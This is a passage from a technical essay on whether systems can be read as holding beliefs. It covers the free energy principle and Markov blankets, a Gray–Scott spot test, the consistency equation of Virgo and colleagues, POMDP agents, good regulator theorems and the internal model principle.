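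The defence is that the principle claims only an average result, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the Bayesian reading emerges "only in expectation". Aguilera and colleagues reply with an analogy from evolution. Organisms may maximise fitness on average, but this is little help in predicting what one organism will do next, because that depends on its particular history. Fixing the blanket state and averaging over everything else also discards a system's history.

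### Does size help?

Supporters of the principle argue that these small linear systems are unrepresentative. Ramstead and colleagues liken them to damped springs with one degree of freedom each, and hold that blankets are hard to construct in small systems but are everywhere in large ones. (Aguilera and colleagues' formulas cover any number of variables, although their simulated examples have six.) According to the sparse coupling conjecture, all sufficiently large random systems in which each state influences only a few others have a Markov blanket.

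*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) gives an exact condition for linear systems of the repaired form. For a given external state and internal state, each sensory state contributes the product of its solenoidal link with the external state and its precision-matrix entry with the internal state. The blanket exists if these products sum to zero for every such pair. The sum is always zero when no sensory state is linked to both the external and the internal state.

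In large systems, a given external state and internal state are unlikely to be linked to the same sensory state. If each is linked at random to 3 of 10 sensory states, the chance that they share none is 29%. With 1,000 sensory states, it is 99.1%. This is why Heins and Da Costa expect blankets in large systems with sparse links. But a blanket requires that no pair share a sensory state. With 100 external and 100 internal states linked the same way to 1,000 sensory states, about 90 of the 10,000 pairs would share one.

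Real links are not random. In a cell or a tissue, a state mostly affects its neighbours, so external states might have links to the outer face of the boundary and internal states to the inner face. If the boundary is thick enough, no pair then overlaps. The argument from size depends on this locality, and Heins and Da Costa say that whether to assume it depends on one's prior assumptions about real systems. They agree with Aguilera and colleagues that, in general, influence and statistical independence have no simple relationship. For nonlinear systems, they also need the solenoidal link between two states not to depend on a third.

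*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) relaxes the requirement itself. A weak blanket requires coupling to be controlled but not necessarily strictly sparse, and such coupling is ubiquitous in high-dimensional systems. This looks like the most promising defence, since it doesn't require a cell membrane to screen perfectly. But having a blanket then becomes a matter of degree, and one has to measure how much dependence gets through.

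*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) acknowledges that many equilibrium systems with sparse connections have Markov blankets where the wiring suggests. It then gives two cases where the wiring is no guide: a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos) and an Ising model (a network of two-state units) driven out of equilibrium.

Searching for blankets directly is difficult because the number of candidates grows very rapidly with the number of components. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that handles this by assuming that a few hidden variables with blanket structure drive everything observed. It can follow blankets that move, as a travelling wave does. But because it assumes a blanket, it will tend to return one, so its output cannot establish whether blankets are common.

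### A test on chemical spots

In the Gray–Scott model, a substrate flows in everywhere and an activator consumes it to make more of itself. John Pearson showed in 1993 that this simple pair of chemical reactions produces spots that grow, split in two and sometimes die. The spots compete for substrate and have clear edges, so they are good candidates for a Markov blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested whether they have one.

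Pearson reduced the inside of each spot to the average activator concentration in its core, and the outside to the average in a ring just beyond its edge. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net flow of the two chemicals across the edge. This is a natural choice because the spot exchanges material with its surroundings through that flow.

Across 1,000 simulation runs, with 566,689 snapshots of individual spots, the inside and outside had a correlation of −0.23. After Pearson removed what the flux could predict linearly, the correlation was −0.18. The flux therefore accounted for 39% of the shared variance (38 to 40% across all of Pearson's data sets), whereas a true blanket would have accounted for all of it.

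A correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the inside reduces uncertainty about the outside and is zero only if the two are independent. Conditioning on the flux raised it from 0.075 to 0.130 nats.

The likely explanation is that flux is a collider, a joint effect of two causes. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Suppose the inside and outside concentrations are unrelated, and we then learn that the inside concentration is 2 higher. If the inside is 5, the outside must be 3. Conditioning on a common effect links its causes. So conditioning on a quantity that mediates exchange, the intuitive choice for a blanket, can strengthen the dependence.

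Pearson checked this by conditioning on the concentrations at the edge itself, which are ordinary states of the system. The mutual information fell to 0.061 nats, as expected if the flux was a collider. But this is only about a fifth less than with no conditioning.

The flux plus a band of the surrounding field did screen off the inside of the spots from the field farther out. Pearson conditioned on both and measured the dependence between the inside and a ring beyond the band, then did the same for discs of equal size in places with no spot.

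| Band around the edge | Dependence for empty discs (nats) | Dependence for spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| none, flux alone | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 pixels wide | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 pixels wide | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 pixels wide | −0.006 | 0.000 |

(The negative values are estimation noise. The top value for spots differs from 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here.)

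A spot's radius is about 21 pixels, so a band 24 pixels wide has more than three times the area of the spot it surrounds. The band screens off the spot from its surroundings because the chemicals spread by diffusion, and a thick enough slab of any such field screens off one side from the other. This is roughly what the locality argument predicts. But the empty discs also pass the test, and sooner, so passing it doesn't distinguish the spots as things that infer.

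Pearson describes several limits of the test. The theory concerns the full state of the field, about two million numbers, whereas the test uses a handful of averages. Averaging the inside and outside doesn't weaken the result, because it can only lose information, and a more detailed description would show at least as much dependence. But a finer description of the edge might screen off the inside from the outside better than its average concentration does. The simulated chemistry also has no noise, unlike the systems in the theory, and the test covers a single instant, though a blanket might need to include the past. I therefore wouldn't say the test rules out every possible blanket around a spot, but it does show that the obvious thin ones fail by a wide margin.

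Pearson also built a variational free energy for the spots, treating the outside of a spot as the hidden state. It rises until a spot divides and then drops, as one might expect if the spots were regulating themselves. However, a crude measure of how far a spot's profile is from the average spot's gives almost the same curve (correlation 0.93). One can calculate this free energy whether or not anything in the chemistry performs inference.

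### Living things do not stay in a steady state

Pearson's field as a whole appears to stay in a statistically stable regime, but no individual spot does. Spots that die do so after a median of 555 time units, and spots that divide do so after a median of 1,265. The correlation between a spot's inside and outside, given the flux, is about four times stronger in older spots than in the youngest third, so the statistics that would define a spot's blanket change over its life.

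Organisms seem to be in the same position, because they grow, age and die, and some things happen to them only once. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer made this kind of objection in 2022, arguing from the enactive approach to cognition, which holds that an organism makes sense of its world through its own history of interactions. If so, Aguilera and colleagues note, a theory built on average flows cannot capture the essential process. In her 2025 book *A Drive to Survive*, Kathryn Nave also questions whether the principle's account of stability fits living things, since organisms must keep rebuilding themselves to exist.

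Treating the steady state as an approximation over a limited period is reasonable for body temperature, which holds fairly steady for decades, so the theorem might apply on that scale. It is much less reasonable for learning or development, where the change is what we want to explain.

### From states to paths

The more ambitious answer, given in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and five co-authors, 2022), is to assume nothing about whether a steady state exists or what form it takes. The paper assigns probabilities to whole paths, which are complete records of how states change over a stretch of time.

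Conditioning on the blanket's full history also connects the two kinds of blanket. If we divide time into short steps, every variable moves at each step by its drift plus its own independent noise, so the probability of a complete record is a product with one factor per variable per step. Each factor contains a variable's new value and whatever influenced it. If the inside and outside never influence each other directly, no factor contains both *e* and *i*. Once we fix the whole record of *s* and *a*, the product therefore splits into a part with only *e* and a part with only *i*. The two are then independent, provided their starting values were independent given the starting blanket. In the first example above, the correlation of 0.15 came from pushes that the present blanket state no longer reflected. The full record contains those pushes, so conditioning on it removes the correlation.

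The new condition also allows for memory. In the example of the bacterium with moving food, an ideal filter violated the old condition because its belief depended on earlier firings. Given the receptor's complete record, that belief adds no information, so the new condition holds.

In this version, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*) pair each blanket path with its most likely internal path and define that internal path's belief as the posterior over external paths given the blanket path. This is the old definition with "state" replaced by "path", so the belief still matches the posterior by construction.

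The replacement changes what we take the belief to be. The bare wire from receptor to gene is in the same state after one firing as after two. But its *path* is a perfect copy of the receptor's record, so one firing and two firings give different paths, and the definition assigns them the correct posteriors of 0.4 and 0.53. By this test, the wire performs Bayesian inference as well as the ideal filter. Yet the wire keeps no record of the earlier firing, so only an observer who wrote down the whole path could recover the belief.

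Mental terms also apply under weak conditions, such as the absence of one direct influence between parts of a system. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith call a system metacognitive if one group of its internal states directly influences another, while the second can influence the first only through the blanket. The first group then encodes beliefs about the second, which encodes beliefs about the world.

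So the path-based version replaces one set of assumptions with another. It requires equations of motion that determine the probability of every path, independent noise, no direct influence between inside and outside, and a consistent map from the most likely internal paths to posteriors. To get from beliefs to planning, Friston and colleagues also assume a "precise particle", which lets them avoid summing over all possible sensory paths and express the probability of a course of action in terms of the free energy expected to result from it.

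None of this requires the organism to return to states it has visited before, which answers the simplest form of the objection. It does still require a fixed list of variables, sorted in advance into inside, outside and blanket. But a sugar molecule that a bacterium eats moves from outside to inside.

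## When can a system's states be read consistently as beliefs?

The free energy principle derives a system's beliefs from the joint statistics of the system and its surroundings. The alternative is to look at the system alone and ask which beliefs an observer could assign to its states without contradiction. Virgo and colleagues made this question a precise test. The bare wire from receptor to gene has already failed an informal version of it, because when food could move, one state of the wire would have had to stand for two different beliefs.

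### The consistency equation

Virgo and colleagues start from a *machine*, meaning anything with a set of states, a set of inputs and an update rule. The rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the input. The wire is a machine with two states. It turns on after a firing and off after a silence, whatever its previous state.

To read a machine as a Bayesian reasoner, an observer has to supply an interpretation map and a model of a hidden variable. The map assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden variable. The model gives, for each current value of the hidden variable, the probability of each combination of its next value and the machine's next input.

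When the machine receives an input, it moves from an old state to a new one. For the reading to be consistent, the belief assigned to the new state must equal the belief assigned to the old state after it is updated by the model's dynamics and then corrected for the input by Bayes' rule.

An interpretation map assigns a belief to each state of a system. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the system moves from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that a Bayesian update would produce from the belief assigned to the old state.

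For finite machines, the consistency equation is

P(*h*, *s* | *y*) = P(*s* | *y*) × ψ(*h* | *y*′),

and it must hold whenever the machine can move from state *y* to state *y*′ on input *s*. Here ψ(*h* | *y*′) is the probability of hidden state *h* in the belief assigned to *y*′. The left side is the probability that the belief at *y*, together with the model, gives to input *s* arriving and *h* being the next hidden state. P(*s* | *y*) is the total probability of the input. Dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule.

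We can use the equation to check that the wire passes when the presence of food is drawn at random, independently, before each reading. We assign a belief of 0.4 to "on" and 0.067 to "off". For a firing, the left side is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the right side is 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16. For a silence, both sides are 0.04. These values don't depend on the previous state, so all four transitions pass.

### The machine that stores a difference

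Consider a machine that watches coin tosses and stores one whole number, the number of heads minus the number of tails. It adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. Suppose an observer's model is that the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and that at a difference of 0 the two are equally likely. Each head then multiplies the odds on the heads-heavy coin by 0.7/0.3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. The belief assigned to a difference of *k* is therefore

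0.7^*k* / (0.7^*k* + 0.3^*k*).

A second observer, whose model is that the coin's bias is 0.6 or 0.4, can use the same formula with those numbers.

| Heads minus tails | Belief in 0.7 rather than 0.3 | Belief in 0.6 rather than 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The entries in both columns follow Bayes' rule however long the machine runs. For example, when the difference is 3, the probability that the next flip is heads in the first reading is 0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3, or about 0.67. The heads-heavy coin contributes 0.65 of that, so after another head the posterior is 0.65 / 0.67 ≈ 0.97, which is the entry for a difference of 4. The same calculation in the second reading gives 0.84, which is its entry for 4. Since both observers attribute correct Bayesian updating to the machine at every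 step, no measurement of its dynamics could show that one of them is wrong.

There are many more such readings. Virgo and colleagues use 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.96 at a difference of 3. The odds at zero also need not be even. If an observer starts from odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the heads-heavy coin, the odds double in every state and the updating stays consistent.

But not every reading is consistent. Suppose the observer's two hypotheses are a bias of 0.7 and a fair coin. A head followed by a tail returns the machine to its starting state, so the belief must also return to its starting value. However, the two tosses multiply the odds on the biased coin by (0.7/0.5) × (0.3/0.5) = 0.84. Two fixed biases satisfy the consistency equation only if they add up to 1 or are identical. If they are identical, the tosses can't distinguish the hypotheses. The equation therefore rules out many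 readings but still allows infinitely many.

Something outside the machine might settle which reading is correct. If a factory built the counter to sort coins it knew had biases of 0.7 or 0.3, we would have a good reason to prefer the first reading. Virgo and colleagues leave open that a designer's intention or a history of natural selection could provide such a reason. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* concludes that the question of which interpretation is correct, so far as it makes sense, is not about the system at all.

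### Counting both outcomes

A machine with more memory supports more readings. The next example of Virgo and colleagues keeps separate counts of heads and tails, each starting from 1. An observer can read it as estimating a bias *h* that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The belief assigned to the counts (*i*, *j*) is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

*h*^(*i*−1) × (1 − *h*)^(*j*−1)

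and whose mean is *i*/(*i* + *j*). At (1, 1) all biases are equally probable. Five heads and two tails take the machine to (6, 3), with a mean of 0.67, and another head takes it to (7, 3), with a mean of 0.70. This is exactly right because the likelihood of a head is *h*. Multiplying the density by *h* raises the first exponent by one, and adding one to the first count does the same.

Statisticians call the Beta family a conjugate prior for coin tosses because a Beta prior always gives a Beta posterior. A program therefore needs to update only two parameters instead of recomputing a whole distribution. In *A Channel-Based Perspective on Conjugate Priors* (2017), Jacobs defines a family of priors as conjugate to a model if some deterministic function takes the old parameters and an observation to the parameters of the correct posterior. Virgo and colleagues show that their consistency equation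 reduces to this definition if the machine is deterministic and the hidden variable never changes. The machine's states are then the parameters, and its update rule is the function.

So every conjugate prior in a statistics textbook gives a machine that has a consistent interpretation. A statistician starts with a model and looks for a convenient family of priors. In the theory of interpretations, as *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes it, one starts instead with an update rule and asks whether any model and family of priors fit it.

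An observer can also assign beliefs to the counting machine using only the difference between its counts. At (6, 3) the difference is 3, which gives a belief of 0.93 in a bias of 0.7, or 0.77 in a bias of 0.6. But an observer cannot assign the counting machine's Beta distributions to the difference machine, because the states (6, 3) and (4, 1) have the same difference and their Beta distributions have different means, 0.67 and 0.80.

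### The ideal reasoner

The Kalman filter, a standard tool of control engineering, is a practical example in which the hidden variable changes. Suppose it tracks the position of a wandering object, and its current estimate has mean 0 and variance 1. The object's movement adds 1 to the variance before the next reading, and the sensor's noise also has a variance of 1. If the sensor reads 3, the new estimate has mean 2 and variance 2/3. The filter stores only these two numbers, and the interpretation map turns them into a bell curve over positions.

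*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) describes what such cases have in common. For any model of a hidden process, we can define an ideal reasoner whose states are probability distributions and whose transitions are exact Bayesian filtering. A consistent interpretation is a transition-preserving map from the physical machine to the ideal reasoner. For example, the Kalman filter's states map onto the normal distributions among the ideal reasoner's states.

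Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, connect the ideal reasoner to determinisation, a classic construction in computer science. It takes an automaton that can move to any of several states on the same input and builds a deterministic one that tracks the set of states the first might be in. If the transitions are probabilistic, the deterministic automaton tracks a distribution over states instead of a set. If only the latest output matters, the construction averages over the possible states without using Bayes' rule. If the intermediate outputs matter too, as they do for someone who has to act along the way, it conditions on each output as it arrives, which is Bayesian filtering. This gives a reason to use Bayesian updating as the standard for reading a machine's states as beliefs, since it results from keeping careful track of a partly observed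 process.

### Noise inside the machine

The consistency equation applies equally to every transition that can happen, whether it happens once in a million times or every time. For finite machines, its requirements therefore depend only on which states can follow which on each input.

Some machines that behave randomly can still be read consistently as having beliefs. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states, which we can call "undecided", "A" and "B". The observer's model is that the world is permanently in condition A or condition B and that each input reveals which. The undecided state stands for even odds and the others for certainty. An input of type A takes the machine from "undecided" to "A" and keeps it there. An input of type B is then *subjectively impossible*, meaning that the belief assigned to the machine's state gives it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would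 require dividing by zero if such an input arrived. Written without the division, both sides of the equation are zero, so the machine can jump to any state at random without breaking consistency.

Random transitions can rule out any non-trivial interpretation. Suppose that any state can follow any other on every input. Pick one state and an input that has positive probability under the belief at that state. The Bayesian update gives a single posterior, but the machine could now be in any of its states, so every state has to carry that posterior. The interpretation is then trivial, because the belief never depends on the state. A non-trivial interpretation of a finite machine therefore needs some transitions to be impossible.

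The consistency requirement is strict. If the wire ends up in the wrong state once in a million readings, whether after a firing or a silence, every transition becomes possible, and the interpretation with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.067 is inconsistent.

This looks like a large obstacle to applying the theory to cells, where chemical noise gives almost any transition some small probability. Some noise is harmless, because many physical states can share one belief, and random movement among them leaves that belief unchanged. But in the bacterium whose protein level tracked the odds on food, any random fluctuation in the level would change the belief without new evidence. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate inference. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* already relaxes the condition for a simpler kind of belief, a set of possibilities without probabilities.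 The updated set may be larger than the evidence warrants, so a system that forgets can still be consistent. Applying the theory to real cells would probably also require a measure of how far a noisy system departs from exact updating.

### Consistent and wrong

The consistency equation contains the machine's update rule, the interpretation map and the model that the observer attributes to the machine, but not the real environment. Moving the machine to a different environment therefore does not change which interpretations are consistent.

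Suppose the difference machine watches a fair coin, and we read its states as beliefs about whether the coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.3. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the difference is 10, so a difference of 10 in either direction would be unremarkable. This reading assigns a difference of 10 a probability of about 0.9998 that the bias is 0.7. Every update was correct given the model, but the result is near certainty in a false hypothesis. More tosses would not help, because neither hypothesis is true.

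The model's structure can also be wrong. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the difference moves between 0 and 1, and the assigned belief between 0.5 and 0.7. A person would soon notice the pattern, but the model treats tosses as independent, and the machine has no state that could record their order.

Subjectively impossible inputs allow even stranger readings. An observer could read the difference machine as a clock, with a hidden variable that goes up by 1 at every step and a model that predicts heads with certainty. Each head then matches the model's prediction, and each tail is impossible under the model, so the equation does not restrict what the machine does after a tail. This reading is formally consistent, and it is not trivial because every state carries a different belief, but the first tail refutes it. Virgo and colleagues mention stricter definitions that would limit this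 freedom, such as requiring a meaningful posterior even after an "impossible" input, but leave them for later work.

An experimenter can test whether a particular reading is consistent by measuring how a cell's states respond to inputs. Whether the beliefs are any good depends on the cell's surroundings, so testing that requires measurements there.

### How the assumptions compare

The free energy principle has several versions. The comparison here is with the theorem for Gaussian steady states that Da Costa and colleagues proved in 2021.

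| | Steady-state theorem | Consistency equation |
|---|---|---|
| What one must know | Joint distribution of inside, blanket and outside | How states respond to inputs |
| Steady state | Required | Not required |
| Markov blanket | Required | Not required |
| Source of the model | The steady-state distribution | The observer |
| Can the model be false? | No | Yes |
| What must match the posterior | The belief for the average internal state | The belief after every possible transition |

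The steady-state theorem does not apply to the difference machine, because the machine's state moves over the whole numbers without ever settling into a fixed distribution. The consistency equation does apply. Using it requires deciding what counts as the system's state and what counts as its input, but this is a much weaker requirement than having a Markov blanket.

The three-variable system of external, blanket and internal states satisfies the steady-state theorem, but its belief changes with every random fluctuation of the internal state, which exact consistency forbids. Virgo and colleagues prove their result about noise only for discrete machines, but they expect something similar to hold more generally, and it is hard to see how this example could be an exception.

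Virgo and colleagues found a counterpart in the free energy literature to each of their ingredients: the internal states are the machine, the sensory states are its inputs, the steady-state distribution supplies the model, and the synchronisation map supplies the interpretation map. They do not know whether these parts obey a consistency equation of their own, presumably one for approximate inference in continuous time. The blanket in the 2021 theorem can also leak, so the sensory states may leave out some of what acts on the machine.

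They also suggest that an observer could combine both approaches by considering every consistent interpretation and then preferring the one whose model is closest to the true environment. This would keep the free energy principle's link to the world without making accuracy true by definition. According to *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Parr has since separated the model from the environment in a setting closer to the original principle.

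### Adding actions and goals

Biehl and Virgo extend the consistency equation to systems that act, using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, a hidden state changes in a way that can depend on the agent's actions, and the agent receives an observation and a reward at each step. The agent's problem is to choose actions that maximize expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

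The standard solution keeps a belief about the hidden state and picks the best action for that belief. The update has to take the action into account. Suppose the bacterium's belief that food is near is 0.067. If it stays where it is, the earlier figures for moving food give a probability of 0.13 that food is near at the next reading. If it swims to a fresh spot, say the probability is 0.2. A firing then raises the belief to 0.29 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, so the same input has to lead to different beliefs after different actions.

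Biehl and Virgo say that a machine whose output depends on its state can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. The beliefs assigned to its states must update consistently when the observer treats its outputs as the actions, and its output in each state must be the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state. They propose calling the pair of machine and POMDP an agent. Their test is whether the physical dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals, whereas the intentional stance is justified by predicting behaviour better than physics does.

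The wire also passes this test in the world where food is near at random, independently each time. Its beliefs update consistently there, and with the losses and gains given earlier, it makes the enzyme only when doing so benefits the bacterium on average. Nothing the bacterium does affects the food, so it doesn't need to plan ahead, and the wire solves the POMDP exactly.

We can choose the goal as freely as the model. The wire's behaviour would still be optimal if the enzyme brought in a reward of anywhere from 2.5 to 15 units. The rewards exist only in the interpretation and the machine never observes them, so its dynamics cannot narrow this range.

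To show that less obvious cases exist, Biehl and Virgo turned Sondik's 1978 solution to a decision problem into a machine. The problem has two hidden states, and actions can change which one holds. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of one of the hidden states, and its output switches from one action to the other at 0.1188. They also prove that, as long as the inputs are subjectively possible, the beliefs assigned to any such machine change exactly as the standard solution requires.

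An agent in this sense is optimal only relative to the model attributed to it, so it can act badly in its real environment. The definition also requires exact updating and perfect choice. Biehl and Virgo say they adopted these conditions because they are precise, not because they are realistic for living organisms.

A consistent reading can treat a machine's states as affecting the hidden variable even if the machine has no outputs. For example, an observer could interpret the needle that swings with the temperature as controlling the temperature, provided that the attributed model includes that influence and the beliefs update accordingly. Unlike the needle, the thermostat affects the room, but the consistency equation does not capture this difference because it does not include the room.

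## Must a system that keeps itself or its surroundings in order have a model?

Unlike the needle, the thermostat keeps the room warm. The idea that this kind of success is evidence of a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It has led to several theorems in which "model" has quite different meanings.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The best-known result is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

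Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability. A room stays comfortable if its regulator heats it in cold weather, cools it in hot weather and otherwise does nothing. If the regulator instead tosses a coin in cold weather to decide whether to heat, the room is comfortable five times in six and cold one time in six, so the entropy of the room's state is 0.65 bits. Always heating in cold weather lowers that entropy to zero.

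The proof generalises this. If a regulator acts at random in some state and its actions lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The theorem states only that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

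Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model and conclude that the brain must model its environment. But a function can give the same output for every input. If a room is so well insulated that it stays comfortable in any weather, the best regulator does nothing, which still counts as a function of the weather. For this reason, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* treats the result as one about random variables and entropy, not models. It also notes that low entropy does not make a regulator useful, giving the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F.

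Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. A regulator that only copied its input to its output would count as a model.

### When memory must hold the posterior

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to regulators with incomplete information, and shows that a good regulator's action is a function of its posterior over the system's state. But this result concerns only behaviour, and even the direct link from receptor to gene can produce the right behaviour.

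Wentworth goes further by adding a delay. Suppose the bacterium takes two readings of food that does not move, and only afterwards gets a signal about whether the food is worth 4 units of energy or 10. Making the enzyme still uses 1 unit, so the threshold for making it is 0.25 if the food is worth 4 units, as before, and 0.1 if it is worth 10.

| Readings | Probability of food | Food worth 4 | Food worth 10 |
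|---|---|---|---|
| Two firings | 0.64 | make enzyme | make enzyme |
| One firing and one silence | 0.16 | do not | make enzyme |
| Two silences | 0.02 | do not | do not |

To respond optimally, the cell must be in a different state for each row when the signal arrives. If storing information uses resources, the cell should not store the order of the readings, which makes no difference to the posterior. Its memory should therefore have exactly one state per posterior. If food were always worth 4, two states would be enough, because the cell could treat posteriors of 0.16 and 0.02 alike.

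Wentworth proves that a system's memory must have a separate state for each different posterior if the system decides optimally, stores as little as possible and may face a varied enough set of later tasks. The tasks are varied enough if, for any two different posteriors, some later signal makes different actions best. The memory does not have to look like a probability. If there are three posteriors to tell apart, any three distinguishable chemical states would do. This is a much better argument for a model than the 1970 good regulator theorem, but its conditions are demanding, and a cell that merely does well enough may not meet them.

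### The internal model principle

A thermostat works by feedback, responding to errors after they occur. Conant and Ashby thought this worse than sensing the cause of a disturbance. A cow in an icy wind, for example, feels the cold on its skin and produces more heat before its blood cools.

Control theory has its own result for feedback, the internal model principle. Roughly, it holds that a feedback regulator must contain a model of its environment's dynamics, although according to *The Internal Model Principle* "every word needs a footnote" in the usual statement. Baltieri and colleagues restate a version by Hepburn and Wonham with four main assumptions:

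1. There is an environment that runs on its own, a plant that the environment disturbs, and a controller that responds to the plant and acts on it.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's changes no longer depend on the plant.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

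For example, suppose the weather cycles through four phases: cold and dry, mild and dry, cold and wet, mild and wet. A room is comfortable if its heater is on in the cold phases and off in the mild ones. The controller switches the heater from on to off or off to on at every step, unless the room is uncomfortable. Skipping a switch then puts the heater back in sync with the weather.

After that, the controller needs no information from the room. Its two states follow the four phases, "on" in every cold phase and "off" in every mild one. The controller has a model in the sense that it is a simplified copy of the weather.

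To turn this model into beliefs, Baltieri and colleagues assign to each controller state the set of environment states that go with it. "On" then means that the weather is cold and may be dry or wet, and "off" means that it is mild and may be dry or wet. They prove that these beliefs change consistently under a version of Bayesian filtering that distinguishes only possible from impossible states.

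However, this filtering is degenerate, because inputs do not affect the posterior. The belief changes from "cold" to "mild" at each step only because the model predicts the change. The attributed model is also coarser than the real weather. In the real weather, a mild dry phase always follows a cold dry one, but in the model either mild phase can follow, because the controller does not distinguish the two mild phases.

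Baltieri and colleagues find the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to motivate. Noise alone can break the third, because if the target allows some margin and random disturbances keep pushing the plant towards the edge of that margin, the controller has to keep responding. Most real thermostats are in this position.

### A set of states that the dynamics never leave

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* needs neither assumption. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci consider an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps without noise. An observer chooses a good set of joint states of agent and environment that count as success, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of joint states, called the regulating set, that the system never leaves once inside.

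A belief is again a set of possible environment states. The belief for a given agent state contains every environment state paired with that agent state in the regulating set. Updating a belief means working out where each possible environment state would lead, given the agent's action, and discarding those that would have produced a different sensor reading. The new belief must contain everything that remains, and may contain more.

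These beliefs update consistently. If the agent is in state *x* and its belief allows environment state *y*, then the pair (*x*, *y*) is in the regulating set. The dynamics never leave that set, so the next pair (*x*′, *y*′) is in it too, which means that the belief assigned to *x*′ allows *y*′. This holds for every *y* that the old belief allowed, so the new belief rules out nothing that is still possible. Conversely, a consistent assignment of sets about the real environment gives a set of joint states that the dynamics never leave.

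For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by 1 degree per step with the heater on and cools by 1 degree per step with it off. The thermostat reads "cold" at 20 degrees or below, "hot" at 24 or above, and "between" otherwise. It turns the heater on when the reading is cold, turns it off when the reading is hot, and otherwise leaves it as it is. In the resulting cycle, the heater is on at 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, and off at 24, 23, 22 and 21. These eight pairs of temperature and heater state form a regulating set.

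| Heater | Next reading | Temperatures still possible | Heater afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | between | 21 to 23 | on | 20 to 23 |
| on | hot | 24 | off | 21 to 24 |
| off | between | 21 to 23 | off | 21 to 24 |
| off | cold | 20 | on | 20 to 23 |

In every row, the resulting belief includes all the temperatures still possible. Unlike in the internal model principle, the belief depends on the input, since "hot" and "between" lead to different beliefs.

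The good set can also depend only on the agent's own state. Suppose a bacterium uses 1 unit of energy per step, food worth 2 units is present at every second step, and the cell dies if its reserves reach zero. The good set is then every state in which the cell has reserves left. With 1 unit left, the cell survives the next step only if food is present now, so the belief for that state is "food is here". With larger reserves, food may be present or absent. A system that regulates only itself is therefore still assigned beliefs about its environment. These beliefs are correct if the cell started in the regulating set, but a cell that started with 1 unit and no food present would have the same belief and die.

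The theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state and therefore only one belief, so its interpretation is trivial. At the other extreme, a detective who gathers clues and questions witnesses until one suspect is left has beliefs that change substantially with the evidence. Artificial-life researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model, and the theorem covers these too because it allows models to vary in how trivial they are.

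The observer chooses what to treat as the agent, what counts as success, and which regulating set accounts for the success. Even for the thermostat, choosing the largest regulating set within 19 to 25 degrees changes the attributed beliefs to 19 to 24 for "on" and 20 to 25 for "off", though the thermostat itself is unchanged. One way to limit the observer's freedom would be to define the good set as exactly the states in which the system still exists, though this would suit organisms better than objects such as doorstops.

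### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many goals, with artificial agents mainly in mind. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see the current one. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

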